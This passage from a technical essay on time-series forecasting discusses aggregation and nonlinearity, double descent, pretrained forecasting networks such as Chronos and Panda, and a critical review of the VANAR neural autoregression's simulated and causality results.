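The variance of the common shock's term, $Ne_t$, grows with $N^2$, while the variance of the household-specific sum grows only with $N$. In a large economy with common shocks, the total therefore follows nearly the same nonlinear rule as each household. Without common shocks, only the household-specific sum remains. It has little connection with past totals, so the total shows little or no nonlinearity.

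Granger and Lee used simulated series of 200 observations to check whether adding series together makes nonlinearity harder to detect. Their tests wrongly reject linearity about 5 per cent of the time when a series is linear. In one of their processes, each value depends on the sign of the previous value but not its size. A test based on a neural network detected the nonlinearity in 98 per cent of single series, but in only 8 per cent of sums of 20 such series with independent shocks. The rate for sums rose to 28 per cent when common shocks supplied half of the shock variance, and to 78 per cent when they supplied nine tenths.

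Adding up observations over time had a similar effect. For the same process, the detection rate fell to 16 per cent in totals over four periods and to about 5 per cent in totals over ten, no higher than for a linear series. Each series of totals still had 200 observations, so the fall was not due to a shorter record. Granger and Lee expected the effect to be weaker for nonlinear relationships between different series, which matter more for a VAR.

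Aggregation can even make nonlinearity easier to find. In another experiment, one variable depended on the square of a second variable plus a lot of noise. The test detected the nonlinearity in 28 per cent of single pairs, but in 87 per cent of totals over 20 pairs when half of the shock variance behind the second variable was common to all pairs. Summing the pairs cancelled most of the individual noise but preserved the common movement.

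Aggregation therefore supports the linear view less when common shocks cause more of the economy's movement. A central bank sets one policy rate for the whole economy, so the effect of the floor on interest rates does not average out, and a banking crisis hits many lenders at once. Aggregation is a better reason to expect linear behaviour in ordinary months than in crises.

### Evidence from brain recordings

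Brain recordings raise the same problem. Individual neurons are highly nonlinear, but most recordings measure the combined activity of very many of them. *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* (Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues, 2023) compared linear and nonlinear forecasts of such recordings from people at rest. It used brain scans of 700 people and recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 patients. Each scan covered 116 brain regions at 1,200 time points, which is not far from the size of FRED-MD.

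Linear autoregressions gave the most accurate one-step forecasts of held-out data in both cases. On the scans, a standard neural network explained a median of about 14 per cent of the variance and did worse than persistence. The network could have reproduced persistence exactly by setting its output weights to zero, so its poor result came from estimation or training, not from a limit on what it could represent. Nozari and colleagues accept that more data or better training might change the ranking.

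Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. When forecasting one region from a single other region, they could estimate the best possible forecast, linear or nonlinear, directly from the joint distribution of the two. Linear regression did just as well. This is strong evidence that those pairwise relationships are close to linear, but it does not cover interactions among many regions.

To find out why, Nozari and colleagues simulated the S-shaped relationship $y = \tanh(x)$ and applied four features of real recordings to it, one at a time:

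- Averaging over about five or more independent pairs of $x$ and $y$ made the relationship between the averages linear. Correlation between the units weakened the effect. In a more realistic model of spiking neurons, linearity took more units, though no more than 100 to 10,000.
- Averaging over time, by filtering out fast movements, also made the relationship linear. Slow-moving series needed heavier filtering.
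- Observation noise hid the curve completely once it was about as strong as the signal.
- A short sample hid the nonlinearity even without noise or averaging. With about 1,000 data points and 40 or more inputs, their most accurate nonlinear method did no better than a linear one.

Macroeconomic data have all four, and a model of three series with 12 monthly lags each already has 36 inputs. As Nozari and colleagues point out, the last result does not apply to a method that assumes the right form of nonlinearity, such as a squared term for the logistic map.

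Nozari and colleagues' procedure could detect nonlinearity when it was there. On a simple simulated chaotic system, a network with ten hidden units was almost perfectly accurate, while a linear model explained about half of the variance. But resting brains have no counterpart to a financial crisis, and Nozari and colleagues expect nonlinearity to appear during demanding tasks. Whether resting activity is linear is also disputed. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) fitted nonlinear models to individual scans in *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, and argue that resting activity is more than random fluctuation around one stable state. Even if they are right, a nonlinear model could have little advantage in forecasting one step ahead.

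### Double descent and effective parameters

Defenders of large models reply that parameter counts are misleading, since many networks forecast well with far more parameters than observations. With 400 observations, the formula for estimation error gives an added error of about 100 per cent of the noise variance for 200 regressors and 2,000 per cent for 380. With 400 regressors, the model fits every observation exactly. With more than 400, infinitely many sets of coefficients do so, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As the number of regressors keeps rising, the test error often falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) named this curve double descent, and Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived it for linear regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless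 Least Squares Interpolation*.

The second descent can occur because the forecasts move closer to the mean, even if the model has not learned more. If the regressors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, estimation error beyond the peak is $\sigma^2 n/(k-n-1)$ for $n$ observations and $k$ regressors. With 400 observations and 4,000 regressors, that is only 11 per cent of the noise variance. But 400 observations can determine the coefficients in only 400 of the 4,000 directions, so on average the model fails to capture 90 per cent of the predictable variance.

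The outcome is better when a few strong common factors carry the signal and the remaining variation spreads evenly over many weak directions. The model then captures the factors, and the noise it fits is spread thinly enough to do little harm, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the double descent curve results from measuring model complexity by the raw parameter count. They show that a minimum-norm regression with more regressors than its $n$ observations is equivalent to ordinary least squares on $n$ regressors built from the full set. Beyond the peak, extra features improve those $n$ regressors without adding to their number. When they plotted error against the effective number of parameters, the U-shape returned. They studied regressions, decision trees and boosting, but not deep networks.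 *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) also proposes replacing the raw count, with a measure that would apply to networks.

For ridge regression the effective number of parameters is

$$1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + z},$$

where $z$ is the penalty, the $d_j^2$ are the variances of the regressors' principal components, and the 1 is for the intercept. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give the example of a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion. It has about one effective parameter, fewer than an unpenalised regression on 15 variables, which has 16. The parameter-count objection is therefore correct about raw counts, but the comparison between 8 and 60 effective parameters still stands. A network with 403 weights may belong on either side of it, depending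 on how strongly training restricts the weights and how much nonlinearity survives the restriction.

Guo and colleagues also show that a second descent can bring little benefit. They forecast US stock returns using models with up to 12,000 random nonlinear features of standard predictors, estimated on windows of 12, 60 or 120 months. The error peaked when the number of features equalled the number of observations and then fell, but never below that of the historical average return. Models with the real predictors did not significantly outperform models with randomly resampled ones.

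Such a failure does not prove that there is nothing to find. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, derive a lower bound on the share of variance that a forecaster who knew the true rule could explain:

$$R_*^2 \ge \frac{R^2 + L}{1 + L} .$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance that the fitted model explains out of sample, and $L$ is the model's estimation error relative to the noise, computed from the predictors alone. For least squares with Gaussian regressors, $L$ is about $k/(n-k-1)$. A model with 60 parameters and 300 observations has an $L$ of 0.25, so if it only forecasts as well as the mean, at least 20 per cent of the variance is predictable in principle. The paper's estimate of the predictable share for US stock returns is 20 per cent or more, against the 1 to 2 per cent that the best models achieve on monthly data. That estimate is doubtful because the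 bound assumes independent shocks with constant variance, which stock returns do not have. Still, a flexible model can lose on a short sample even when the nonlinearity is real. Until someone finds a way to learn the nonlinearity from the available data, the linear forecast is the better one to use.

Carriero and colleagues traced the double descent curve on FRED-MD, a macroeconomic dataset. They split 798 months into two halves and forecast inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment with linear models of increasing size. The 122 available predictors were far fewer than the 399 training months, so they added synthetic copies of the whole panel. Each copy kept the panel's estimated common factors and replaced the rest of each series with fresh random noise. For all four forecast series, the error rose sharply near 399 parameters, then fell and levelled off.

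They also proved that benign overfitting can occur in data with a factor structure if weak directions far outnumber observations. Real panels do not meet this condition. Even if all 122 directions were equally weak, there would be more than three observations per direction, and the theory requires that ratio to approach zero.

As the number of synthetic copies grows without limit, the forecast approaches a kernel ridge regression, which weights past months by how closely their common factors resemble today's. The kernel is an inner product of the estimated common components, so the forecast is linear in the factors. The large model therefore approaches a small linear model with shrinkage, and the variance of the noise in the individual series determines the size of the penalty.

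Carriero and colleagues compared this limiting model with an ordinary factor model, which estimates its coefficients on the same factors by least squares without shrinkage. Over about 56 years of monthly forecasts from ten-year windows, the limiting model was more accurate for 92 per cent of the series one month ahead, but its average RMSE was only 1 per cent lower. On quarterly data, the average gain one quarter ahead was 5 per cent. Estimation error may explain the difference. According to the formula, with ten regressors it adds 9 per cent of the noise variance in a window of 120 months and 34 per cent in a window of 40 quarters, so shrinkage has more to correct in the quarterly data. The comparison included neither a Bayesian VAR nor a neural network, so it supports shrinkage in linear models but does not show any gain from nonlinearity.

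## The case for pretrained networks

Economists usually choose the prior of a Bayesian VAR by hand. A pretrained forecasting network, also known as a time-series foundation model, learns something like a prior by training on many other series. If enough of those series behave like the one being forecast, the short sample is needed only to identify which kind of series it is. A forecaster could then use a flexible nonlinear model without estimating it from a few hundred months of data.

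### How pretraining works

Pretraining starts with a large collection of series, real or simulated. From each one, the developers cut out a stretch of past values $x$, called the context, and the value $y$ that came next. They then train a single network $f$ with weights $w$ on all these pairs together, for example by minimising

$$\sum_n \left(y_n - f_w(x_n)\right)^2 .$$

After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. To forecast a new series, the user feeds its past values into the network as context, and the network outputs the forecast. This is a zero-shot forecast because the network is not trained on the new series.

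The same weights can still apply different rules to different series, which is known as in-context learning. With enough training pairs and a flexible enough network, the best $f$ is the average outcome given the context. If the collection contains several kinds of series, that average is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, g_i(x) ,$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the best forecast for a series of kind $i$, and $P(i \mid x)$ is the probability that a series with context $x$ is of that kind. Suppose half the collection consists of random walks and half of white noise around zero. The best forecast is the latest value for a random walk and zero for white noise, so the network should multiply the latest value by the probability that the series is a random walk. After two or three observations that probability may still be near one half. After a few dozen it is usually close to 0 or 1, and the network in effect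 uses the right model.

Identifying a rule can take far fewer observations than estimating one. Suppose the collection has 1,000 equally common kinds of series, and the forecasts for any two kinds typically differ by half the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, each observation raises the odds of the true kind against any one rival by about 13 per cent on average, so the odds reach 1,000 to 1 after about 55 observations. With a million kinds, reaching odds of a million to 1 takes only about 110 observations. Doubling the variance of the noise doubles both numbers.

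The rest of the estimation error depends mainly on the pretraining data. The data must include enough series for the network to learn the separate rules and how to tell them apart, and some of those series must resemble the target. If none do, the forecast will be based on the kinds of training series that fit best, even if they fit poorly, and a longer context may not correct it. The Minnesota prior is safer in this respect because it gives every set of VAR coefficients some probability, so enough data will override it.

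### A network trained on a simulated economy

Economists can guarantee the resemblance by simulating the collection themselves. Koshelev, Ponomarenko and Seleznev (2023), in *Amortized Neural Networks for Agent-Based Model Forecasting*, did this with an agent-based model, which simulates individual households and firms and adds up their actions. Their model had 500 consumers, 50 firms, a bank and a government. They ran it 510,000 times, each time drawing its parameters, such as the share of income that consumers spend, at random from a prior and keeping 200 periods. They then trained a network on 500,000 of these simulated histories and used it to forecast the other 10,000.

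They compared the network to a VAR with a ridge penalty, which they re-estimated on each test history as it grew, starting with 100 periods. In the four-variable version, the network's RMSE relative to the VAR's was as follows.

| Variable | 1 period ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Consumption | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Loans | 0.86 | 0.81 |

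The network had more information than the VAR. It was trained on half a million histories from the same model and prior that produced the test data, while the VAR's coefficients came from one history at a time. The VAR had a smaller advantage, since Koshelev and colleagues chose its lag order and penalty on the test data. They used the VAR to check that the network had trained properly, reasoning that no model fitted to the test histories should beat a well-trained network.

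A second experiment used the same type of network, trained on a million series from a linear autoregression with one lag, again with random parameters. An autoregression of the right form, fitted to each test series, had a mean squared error 0.9 per cent higher than the network's one step ahead and 5.5 per cent higher 12 steps ahead. The network did better because it had learned which parameter values were likely; nonlinearity cannot explain the gap, since every series was linear. In the simulated economy, the gains may combine this effect with gains from modelling real nonlinearity. A Bayesian VAR with a prior estimated from the same simulations would help to separate the two, but the study did not include one. It also did not test the network on data from a real economy.

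### Chronos and 135 chaotic systems

No simulator matches a real economy closely, so most pretrained forecasters learn from large, mixed collections of time series instead. Chronos, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, rescales a series and rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels. It treats these levels like words and uses a language model to predict the next one. Its training data contained about 100 billion observations from 42 real and synthetic sources, but none from chaotic systems.

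That made chaos a good test of whether pretraining carries over to unfamiliar series, with little risk of leakage. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, simulated 135 chaotic systems from 20 starting points each. They used five sizes of Chronos, from 8 million to 710 million parameters, to forecast the next 300 points of each series from 512 points of context. They also trained five other models from scratch on the same 512 points: a quadratic NVAR, an LSTM (a recurrent network), a small transformer, and two networks designed for forecasting, TiDE and NBEATS. At one point a month, 512 points would cover about 43 years, within the range of macroeconomic records.

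The three largest versions of Chronos stayed accurate for longer than every trained model except NBEATS. Their percentage error typically stayed below a fixed limit for nearly one Lyapunov time (30 steps). In a further comparison with NBEATS, Zhang and Gilpin varied the context from 5 to 512 points, and Chronos kept improving as the context grew. However, it could not use more than 512 points, whereas recurrent networks and NVARs can forecast further ahead with more data. The advantage over most trained networks therefore applies to short records.

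The test left out linear VARs, and its design put the NVAR at a disadvantage. Every model forecast each variable separately, so none could use the links between variables that a VAR or NVAR normally relies on. When the trained models received all the variables together, their errors fell. Gauthier and colleagues' NVAR, which forecast the Lorenz system for about five Lyapunov times, used all three variables.

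The simulated series were also noise-free and had stable long-run behaviour. When Zhang and Gilpin made the fluctuations shrink over time, Chronos lost accuracy, and it lost more as this drift got stronger. Many economic series drift too. Since 2024, developers have released models that accept longer contexts and several variables at once, including Chronos-2. But Zhang and Gilpin's next paper raised doubts about what such models learn from pretraining.

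### Context parroting

In the 2024 test, Chronos often found an earlier stretch of the context that resembled the latest values and copied what had followed it. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned this habit into an algorithm with no trained weights:

1. Take the last $D$ values of the context.
2. Measure their distance from every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out the most recent ones.
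3. Find the closest stretch and copy the values that came after it, repeating them if the forecast needs to be longer.

The logistic map series from earlier (0.30, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32, 0.87) shows how well this can work. With $D = 2$, we match the last two values, 0.32 and 0.87, to the closest earlier pair, 0.30 and 0.84. The forecast is the four values that followed that pair, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09. The true continuation is 0.45, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.17. This forecast uses only eight observations and no knowledge of the rule, but it is far better than the constant 1/2, which is the best any linear model can do.

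Parroting beat all six pretrained models in the comparison (Chronos, Chronos Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix) on the 135 chaotic systems with 512 points of context. With a tiny amount of observation noise, parroting had a mean absolute error of 0.23 standard deviations at one Lyapunov time, compared with 0.30 for Chronos and 0.38 to 0.49 for Chronos Bolt, TimesFM and Time-MoE.

Only some of these models copy. Forecasts from TimesFM and Time-MoE, which minimise squared error in training, tended to flatten towards the mean while the series was still predictable. The mean is the right forecast only once a chaotic series has become unpredictable. Chronos does copy, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest a reason. Transformers trained on text develop circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. Several such circuits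 together could perform context parroting. If so, part of what pretraining provides is a general method for searching the context, with little knowledge of how particular kinds of system behave.

Copying works much less well on noisy series. Suppose process noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the algorithm finds a perfect match. The copied value and the actual outcome contain different shocks, so the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, twice the noise floor. By the least-squares formula, estimating a VAR equation with 37 coefficients from 800 months of data adds only about 5 per cent to the floor. Averaging the outcomes after ten equally good matches would cut the excess error from copying from 100 to 10 per cent of the floor, but a short record rarely contains ten good matches.

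Observation noise also makes forecasts less accurate, because it makes similar stretches of a series harder to match. When Zhang and Gilpin raised this noise from 0.1 to 10 per cent of each series' standard deviation, parroting stayed accurate for 1.04 Lyapunov times, down from 2.17. Chronos stayed accurate for 0.89, down from 1.68, so parroting kept only a small lead.

The length of the context matters even more for the third view. On short contexts, which may contain no close match, Chronos beat parroting, partly because it can continue a local trend. As the context grows, the distance to the nearest match and the one-step error both shrink roughly as $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the context length and $d$ is the fractal dimension of the system, a measure of how much space its path fills. With $d = 2$, halving the error takes four times as much data, and with $d = 5$ it takes 32 times as much.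 Pretraining therefore helps most on short records of complicated systems, where searching the past is least useful.

### Networks pretrained on dynamical systems

If pretraining works better on data that resembles the target, a network pretrained on chaotic systems should forecast other chaotic systems better than Chronos does. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) tested this in *Panda* with a transformer that reads all the variables of a system together. They started from 129 known chaotic systems, altered their parameters and joined them in pairs to make about 20,000 new ones. On about 9,300 unseen systems, also with 512 points of context, Panda's median absolute error over 128 steps was 0.35. Chronos with 200 million parameters, about ten times as many as Panda, had an error of 0.55. A 20-million-parameter Chronos retrained on the chaotic systems reached 0.46, so the training data explains part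 of Panda's advantage.

Variety in the pretraining data mattered as well as quantity. Lai and colleagues trained eight versions of Panda on the same total number of observations, ranging from about 156 systems with 128 starting points each to 20,000 systems with one starting point each. Error on unseen systems fell as the number of distinct training systems rose. A large macroeconomic database may therefore be less useful for pretraining than its size suggests, because many of its series follow the same few common factors.

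*ChaosNexus* (2025) reports similar evidence from weather data, where models pretrained on simulated chaotic systems forecast much better than models pretrained on larger general collections. Weather is a favourable case, since it follows physical laws that resemble the simulated equations. Even on simulated systems, forecasts may not stay accurate. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda and Chronos-2 on a simulated food chain, in a safe state and during collapse. Panda was accurate for several cycles before its forecasts diverged from the system's actual path, while Chronos-2 had limited accuracy even at first.

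Neither *Context Parroting* nor the main comparison in *Panda* compared Panda with parroting. DynaMix, a small recurrent model with about 10,000 parameters, was compared with parroting, and its forecasts were less accurate. In very long forecasts, DynaMix was better than parroting at reproducing how fast nearby paths separate, but worse at reproducing the systems' fractal dimension. DynaMix also needs contexts longer than 512 points to perform best.

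Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, took DynaMix apart to find out what its pretraining had achieved. They simplified it in stages, checking at each one that it still forecast well, and arrived at a rule that needs only one parameter:

$$z_{t+1} = c_{\tau+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau) .$$

Here $z_t$ is the current state, $c_\tau$ is the closest point in the context and $c_{\tau+1}$ is the point that followed it. With $\alpha = 0$ the rule copies $c_{\tau+1}$, which is context parroting if each point consists of several successive values. With $\alpha = 1$ it adds the change that followed the match to the current state. With $\alpha > 1$ it makes small differences grow, as they do in a chaotic system. Copying cannot do this, because its forecasts always end in a repeating cycle.

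In a test on 54 systems, the rule generally did better than parroting, Panda, DynaMix, Chronos and Chronos-2. In one version, Hemmer and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.006 for every system, a value they had estimated from 30 other systems. This version performed about as well as networks trained separately on each system. Only $\alpha$ came from pretraining, and the rest of the forecast came from the context. But the context was 2,000 points long, which is equivalent to 167 years of monthly data.

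## A neural model tested on simulated chaos and Philippine growth

Pretraining is one way around a short sample. Cabanilla and Go (2019), in *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions*, make a bolder claim for a network trained only on the series it has to forecast. They report that their vector autoencoder nonlinear autoregression (VANAR) beats a VAR on a chaotic system even with heavy noise or only 50 observations, and forecasts Philippine economic growth with less than a third of the VAR's error. If this is right, a flexible model may need far fewer observations than estimated above. Their simulations show a clear gain from nonlinearity on long, clean series, but the evidence on noise, short samples and the economy is much weaker.

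### The model

VANAR starts with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder $E$ turns the vector of lagged values $x_t$ into a few numbers, and the decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $x_t$ from them. Training makes $D(E(x_t))$ as close as possible to $x_t$. A second network $N$ then forecasts from the lagged values and the compressed features together:

$$\hat y_t = N\big(x_t, E(x_t)\big).$$

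Each series has its own equation in $N$, with two hidden layers that often have 3,000 to 5,000 ReLU units each. With nine lags of two series and 3,000 units per layer, each equation has about 9 million weights, excluding the autoencoder. A VAR equation with the same lags has 18 coefficients. Cabanilla and Go mention no penalty on the weights, so any shrinkage must come from the training procedure, which uses a low learning rate.

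They added the autoencoder because forecasters often improve a model by computing extra features by hand, and the number of possible features grows very quickly when several series interact. However, the encoder sees only the same lagged values as the rest of the model, so it adds no information. It also learns to rebuild past values rather than to forecast, so it may keep patterns that vary a lot but predict little. Azimov and colleagues avoid this problem with joint training.

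VANAR is meant to use the lag order that the Akaike criterion selects for the VAR. If that order is below four, Cabanilla and Go turn off the autoencoder, which leaves an ordinary neural autoregression. They also use a univariate version that forecasts each series from its own past.

### The simulated system

The main test uses two coupled logistic maps:

$$X_t = X_{t-1}(3.8 - 3.8X_{t-1} - 0.02Y_{t-1})$$
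$$Y_t = Y_{t-1}(3.5 - 3.5Y_{t-1} - 0.1X_{t-1}) .$$

The equations come from *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012), where $X$ and $Y$ stand for two species. The two series can rise and fall together for a while and then move in opposite directions. Over 1,000 steps their correlation was 0.005, although each affects the other.

Most of the chaos is in $X$. On its own, a logistic map becomes chaotic only when its growth rate exceeds about 3.57, and the rate for $Y$ is 3.5. Without $X$, it settles into a cycle of four values, roughly 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501. Each pass through the cycle removes about 97 per cent of any remaining deviation, so after a short time

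$$Y_t = Y_{t-4}$$

holds almost exactly. This is a linear autoregression with four lags, which explains why a linear model makes almost no error on $Y$ in the scenario without interaction. The rule behind the series is nonlinear, but once the series repeats, a linear model needs only the repetition.

When the interaction is switched on, $X$ disturbs the cycle. Sugihara and colleagues suggest that a VAR still forecasts $Y$ well because it can approximate the behaviour around the cycle's four points and use lags of $X$ to account for the disturbances. Half of the comparisons on this "chaotic" system therefore involve forecasting a fairly regular series.

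Cabanilla and Go ran four scenarios: the system as written, the system without interaction, and two versions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.01. They explain that they added the noise only after simulating the whole system, so it is observation noise, although their equations include it in the recursion as if it were process noise. The larger noise level is about two fifths of the standard deviation of $X$.

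For each scenario, they trained the models on 850, 250 or 50 observations and forecast the next 20 steps. (The main text gives the middle length as 350, but the detailed results give 250.) The table shows some of the 20-step RMSEs. The last column is for a linear autoregression on the series' own past.

| Series | Noise | Observations | VANAR | VAR | Univariate autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
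| $X$ | none | 850 | 0.136 | 0.257 | 0.230 |
| $X$ | none | 250 | 0.120 | 0.206 | 0.242 |
| $X$ | none | 50 | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| $X$ | 0.01 | 850 | 0.177 | 0.257 | 0.231 |
| $X$ | 0.01 | 250 | 0.254 | 0.210 | 0.246 |
| $X$ | 0.01 | 50 | 0.213 | 0.266 | 0.243 |
| $X$ | 0.1 | 250 | 0.048 | 0.261 | 0.262 |
| $X$ | 0.1 | 50 | 0.259 | 0.303 | 0.310 |
| $Y$ | 0.1 | 850 | 0.097 | 0.140 | 0.104 |
| $Y$ | 0.1 | 250 | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.104 |
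| $Y$ | 0.1 | 50 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.129 |

VANAR beat the VAR in 44 of the 48 comparisons (four scenarios, three sample sizes, two series and two horizons), although Cabanilla and Go write that it did so in every scenario and at every sample size. One loss was for $X$ with 250 observations and noise of 0.01, where VANAR's 20-step error was 0.254 and the VAR's was 0.210.

VANAR's advantage over the VAR is clearest with 850 noise-free observations. Its 20-step error for $X$ was about half the VAR's, and its error over the first ten steps was less than a third (0.087 against 0.293). For $Y$, its error over ten steps was a tenth of the VAR's (0.006 against 0.060). $X$ has a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so a constant forecast would do about as well as the VAR. This fits the earlier result that a linear model can learn nothing about the chaotic logistic map.

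With 50 noise-free observations, VANAR's advantage on $X$ disappeared. VANAR, the VAR, the univariate autoregression and a constant forecast all had errors of about 0.25. VANAR did better on $Y$ with 50 observations and noise of 0.1. Its error was 0.107, close to the noise floor of 0.1, while the univariate autoregression's was 0.129. This result best supports the claim about short, noisy samples, but $Y$ is the more regular of the two series.

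### Errors below the noise floor

Some of the errors in the table are too small to be real. When the test values contain noise of 0.1, even a perfect forecast has an expected error of 0.1. A short test can give a slightly lower error by chance, but VANAR's reported ten-step error for $X$, with 250 observations and this noise, was 0.034.

For a perfect forecaster, the ten squared errors divided by the noise variance add up to a chi-squared variable with ten degrees of freedom, which has an average of 10. An RMSE of 0.034 makes this sum about 1.1, and the probability of a sum that low is about 3 in 10,000. For $Y$, the reported ten-step error was 0.011, and the probability of an error that low is less than 1 in 100 million.

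Perhaps Cabanilla and Go scored these forecasts against the noise-free series. That could explain $Y$, since a model can average out much of the noise over many passes through a nearly regular cycle. It explains $X$ poorly, because there an error in the starting value grows by about half at each step on average, or more than fiftyfold in ten steps. To keep the ten-step RMSE near 0.034, a forecaster would typically need to know the starting value to within about 0.001, but the latest reading is off by about 0.1. Older readings help little because their errors have had longer to grow.

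Two other comparisons suggest a mistake. VANAR's 20-step error for $X$ with 250 observations was 0.120 without noise, 0.254 with noise of 0.01, and 0.048 with noise of 0.1, so it was lowest when the data were noisiest. The linear models' errors for $Y$ in that last run, 0.104 and 0.131, are about what noisy test values would produce. Either the models were not all scored against the same values, or some of the reported numbers are wrong. The four comparisons from this run are among VANAR's 44 wins and include its largest margins under heavy noise, but they should not count as evidence that the model copes with noise.

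### How much the simulations can show

The 48 comparisons are far from independent. They come from 12 combinations of scenario and sample size, and the ten-step test is the first half of the 20-step test. Each noisy scenario uses only one noise draw. Some stretches of a chaotic path are much easier to forecast than others, and because each sample size was tested on a single stretch, the effect of more data can't be separated from the difficulty of the stretch. With noise of 0.01, for example, VANAR's error for $X$ rose from 0.213 to 0.254 when the training data increased from 50 to 250 observations, then fell to 0.177 with 850. Better-designed tests repeat the experiment over many starting points and noise draws.

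The VAR is also a weak benchmark. Cabanilla and Go estimated it by least squares without shrinkage. This matters little with 850 observations and 14 lags. By the earlier formula, the 28 coefficients then add estimation error equal to 3 to 4 per cent of the noise variance. With 50 observations and five lags, ten coefficients add nearly 30 per cent. Shrinkage could therefore help the VAR most in the short samples, where VANAR's lead is already small or doubtful. The univariate autoregression, which has half as many coefficients, often beat the VAR. It came within 5 per cent of the noise floor for $Y$ with 850 observations and noise of 0.1.

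The lag orders also show how badly a VAR suits this system. The true rule uses one lag, but the Akaike criterion chose 14 lags for 850 noise-free observations and 25 when the noise was 0.1. A linear model uses long lags to approximate a rule it cannot represent. Sugihara and colleagues had the same problem when a different selection method chose 23 lags from 3,000 observations. In the shortest noise-free sample, VANAR's reported lag order was 14 and the VAR's was 4, although the two were supposed to match. Fourteen lags leave only 36 of the 50 observations as training targets.

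A nonlinear benchmark would have been more informative. Both equations contain only $X$, $Y$, $X^2$, $XY$ and $Y^2$ from the previous step, so a quadratic NVAR with one lag and a constant needs six coefficients per equation. Without noise, six transitions are normally enough to recover the rule exactly. The forecast would then be practically perfect for all 20 steps, because rounding error is still negligible after growing a few thousandfold. VANAR had 850 observations, but its error for $X$ was 0.136, so it learned only some of the nonlinearity that the VAR missed. The comparison is a little unfair to VANAR, since a real forecaster would not know that the rule was quadratic, but squares and products are among the first features anyone would try.

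### Tests of causality

Economists also use VARs to ask whether one series affects another. The usual tool is Granger causality, named after Clive Granger: $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if past values of $X$ improve forecasts of $Y$ that already use its own past. Cabanilla and Go turn this into a score,

$$1 - \frac{\text{RMSE with both series}}{\text{RMSE with the series' own past only}} ,$$

and conclude that there is an effect whenever the score is positive on the test data. With 850 noise-free observations, VANAR's 20-step scores were 0.56 for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ and 0.23 for the reverse. The VAR's were both negative, so it missed both effects.

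They report that VANAR identified the correct relationships in 11 of 12 cases and the VAR in 6. Three of the VAR's six successes came from the scenario without interaction, where the correct finding is that the second series does not help, so a model that always got worse with more inputs would be right every time.

The detailed errors do not fully support this count. With 50 observations and noise of 0.1, VANAR's 20-step error for $X$ was 0.259, higher than the 0.226 of its univariate version. By the paper's own definition, VANAR missed the effect of $Y$ on $X$, yet the paper lists the case as correct. With 250 observations and noise of 0.01, VANAR also narrowly missed the effect of $X$ on $Y$ at 20 steps. At least two of the VAR's listed successes fail in the same way. Even VANAR's one reported failure is doubtful, because it depends on a univariate error of 0.050 for $Y$ under noise of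 0.1, which is also implausibly low.

There is a deeper problem with using Granger causality on this system, which Sugihara and colleagues had already pointed out. In a deterministic system, the past of $Y$ can contain all the relevant information about $X$. Rearranging the second equation shows how:

$$X_{t-1} = 10\left(3.5 - 3.5Y_{t-1} - \frac{Y_t}{Y_{t-1}}\right).$$

Two successive values of $Y$ determine the earlier value of $X$. The first equation then gives $X_t$, and the second gives $Y_{t+1}$. A perfect univariate network could therefore forecast $Y$ without $X$, and adding $X$ would not improve the forecast. On noise-free data, a positive score shows only that the univariate network has not learned everything it could, and the test becomes less reliable as the network improves.

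Noise makes the inferred values of $X$ less accurate, because the factor of 10 in the formula magnifies measurement errors. If $Y_{t-1}$ is 0.5, an error of 0.01 in $Y_t$ changes the inferred value of $X_{t-1}$ by 0.2, so a direct record of $X$ becomes useful again. But a small improvement on one 20-step path could also be due to chance, and Cabanilla and Go do not test for that.

Sugihara and colleagues ran formal Granger tests on the same two equations, using an error-correction form of the VAR. With 300 noise-free observations, the test detected the effect of $X$ on $Y$ but missed the weaker reverse effect. With 3,000, it detected both, but the model needed 49 coefficients to describe each series. They proposed convergent cross mapping instead, which checks whether the history of one variable can be used to recover the state of the other, and whether the recovery improves as the record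 gets longer.

### The response to a shock

In the third test, Cabanilla and Go added 0.1 to $Y$ at step 850 of the noise-free system and forecast how $X$ would change. Economists call such a change an impulse response and estimate it to learn, for example, how a rise in interest rates affects output. The true response is unknown in real data because nobody can observe the same economy without the shock. A simulation can be run with and without the shock, and the difference between the two runs is the true response.

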